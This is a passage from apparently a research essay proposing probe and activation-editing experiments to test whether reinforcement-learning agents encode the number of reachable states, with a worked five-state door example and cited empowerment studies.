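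Failing to find the total in a network would mean little unless the agent was good at reaching its goals and the same kind of network could learn the total from correct answers. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) makes both checks for a different quantity, the state of a hidden machine. Its agents choose some of the symbols in a sequence that drives the machine from state to state, and they earn a reward if it ends in the right one. Allchin measures separately how much reward the agent earns, whether a probe can find the machine's state in its network, and whether the same kind of network can learn the state when trained on it directly. For machines in which no symbol ever merges two states, the probe failed in 86 of 103 cases, although the networks had the capacity to track the state. Most of these agents also earned little reward.

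The probes need to be tested on an agent known to contain something like the total. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) presents a method that explicitly estimates how many states an agent can reliably reach. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026), an empowerment estimate was highest at a maze's two corridor junctions and lower in corners and dead ends. If the probes failed on agents like these, their failure on ordinary agents would not be evidence that those agents lack the total. The maze result also shows why the matched pairs are necessary, since junctions are both open and central.

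When an agent learns its goal late, its expected return before then is almost the same as mean reachability, so a probe for the total could succeed just by finding the network's value estimate. Experimenters could check whether the total can still be decoded after the agent knows its goal, when the value estimate concerns only that goal. They could also make some goals more common than others and see whether the probe's output tracks the number of reachable cells or the average weighted by goal frequency.

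The two versions of the five-state example provide a simple causal test. Suppose the agent at S makes one move before it learns its goal, with all five states equally likely. Staying is worth 0.884. Moving to H is worth 0.56 if the door locks and 0.902 if it stays open. The agent should therefore stay in the first version and move in the second, whereas an agent that already knows its goal can use the same policy in both. (The difference between 0.884 and 0.902 is small, but a larger building could widen it.)

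If the agent chooses by scoring each possible next state, the experimenters can edit the network's activity for H alone. In the version where the door locks, they would raise the encoded total to the level it has when the door is open. If the network uses the total, the agent should now move to H. The experimenters should take the change in activity from a building where a different door opens up the same amount of space, so that the edit doesn't simply encode that this door is open. To check this, they would keep the edit in place and set the goal to S, whose value from H should still be 0.

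Random edits of the same size should have much less effect. The experimenters should also make the same edit in agents that always know their goals. If the probe finds the total in those agents but the edit doesn't change what they do, many-goal training has made the total decodable without giving the agents a use for it.
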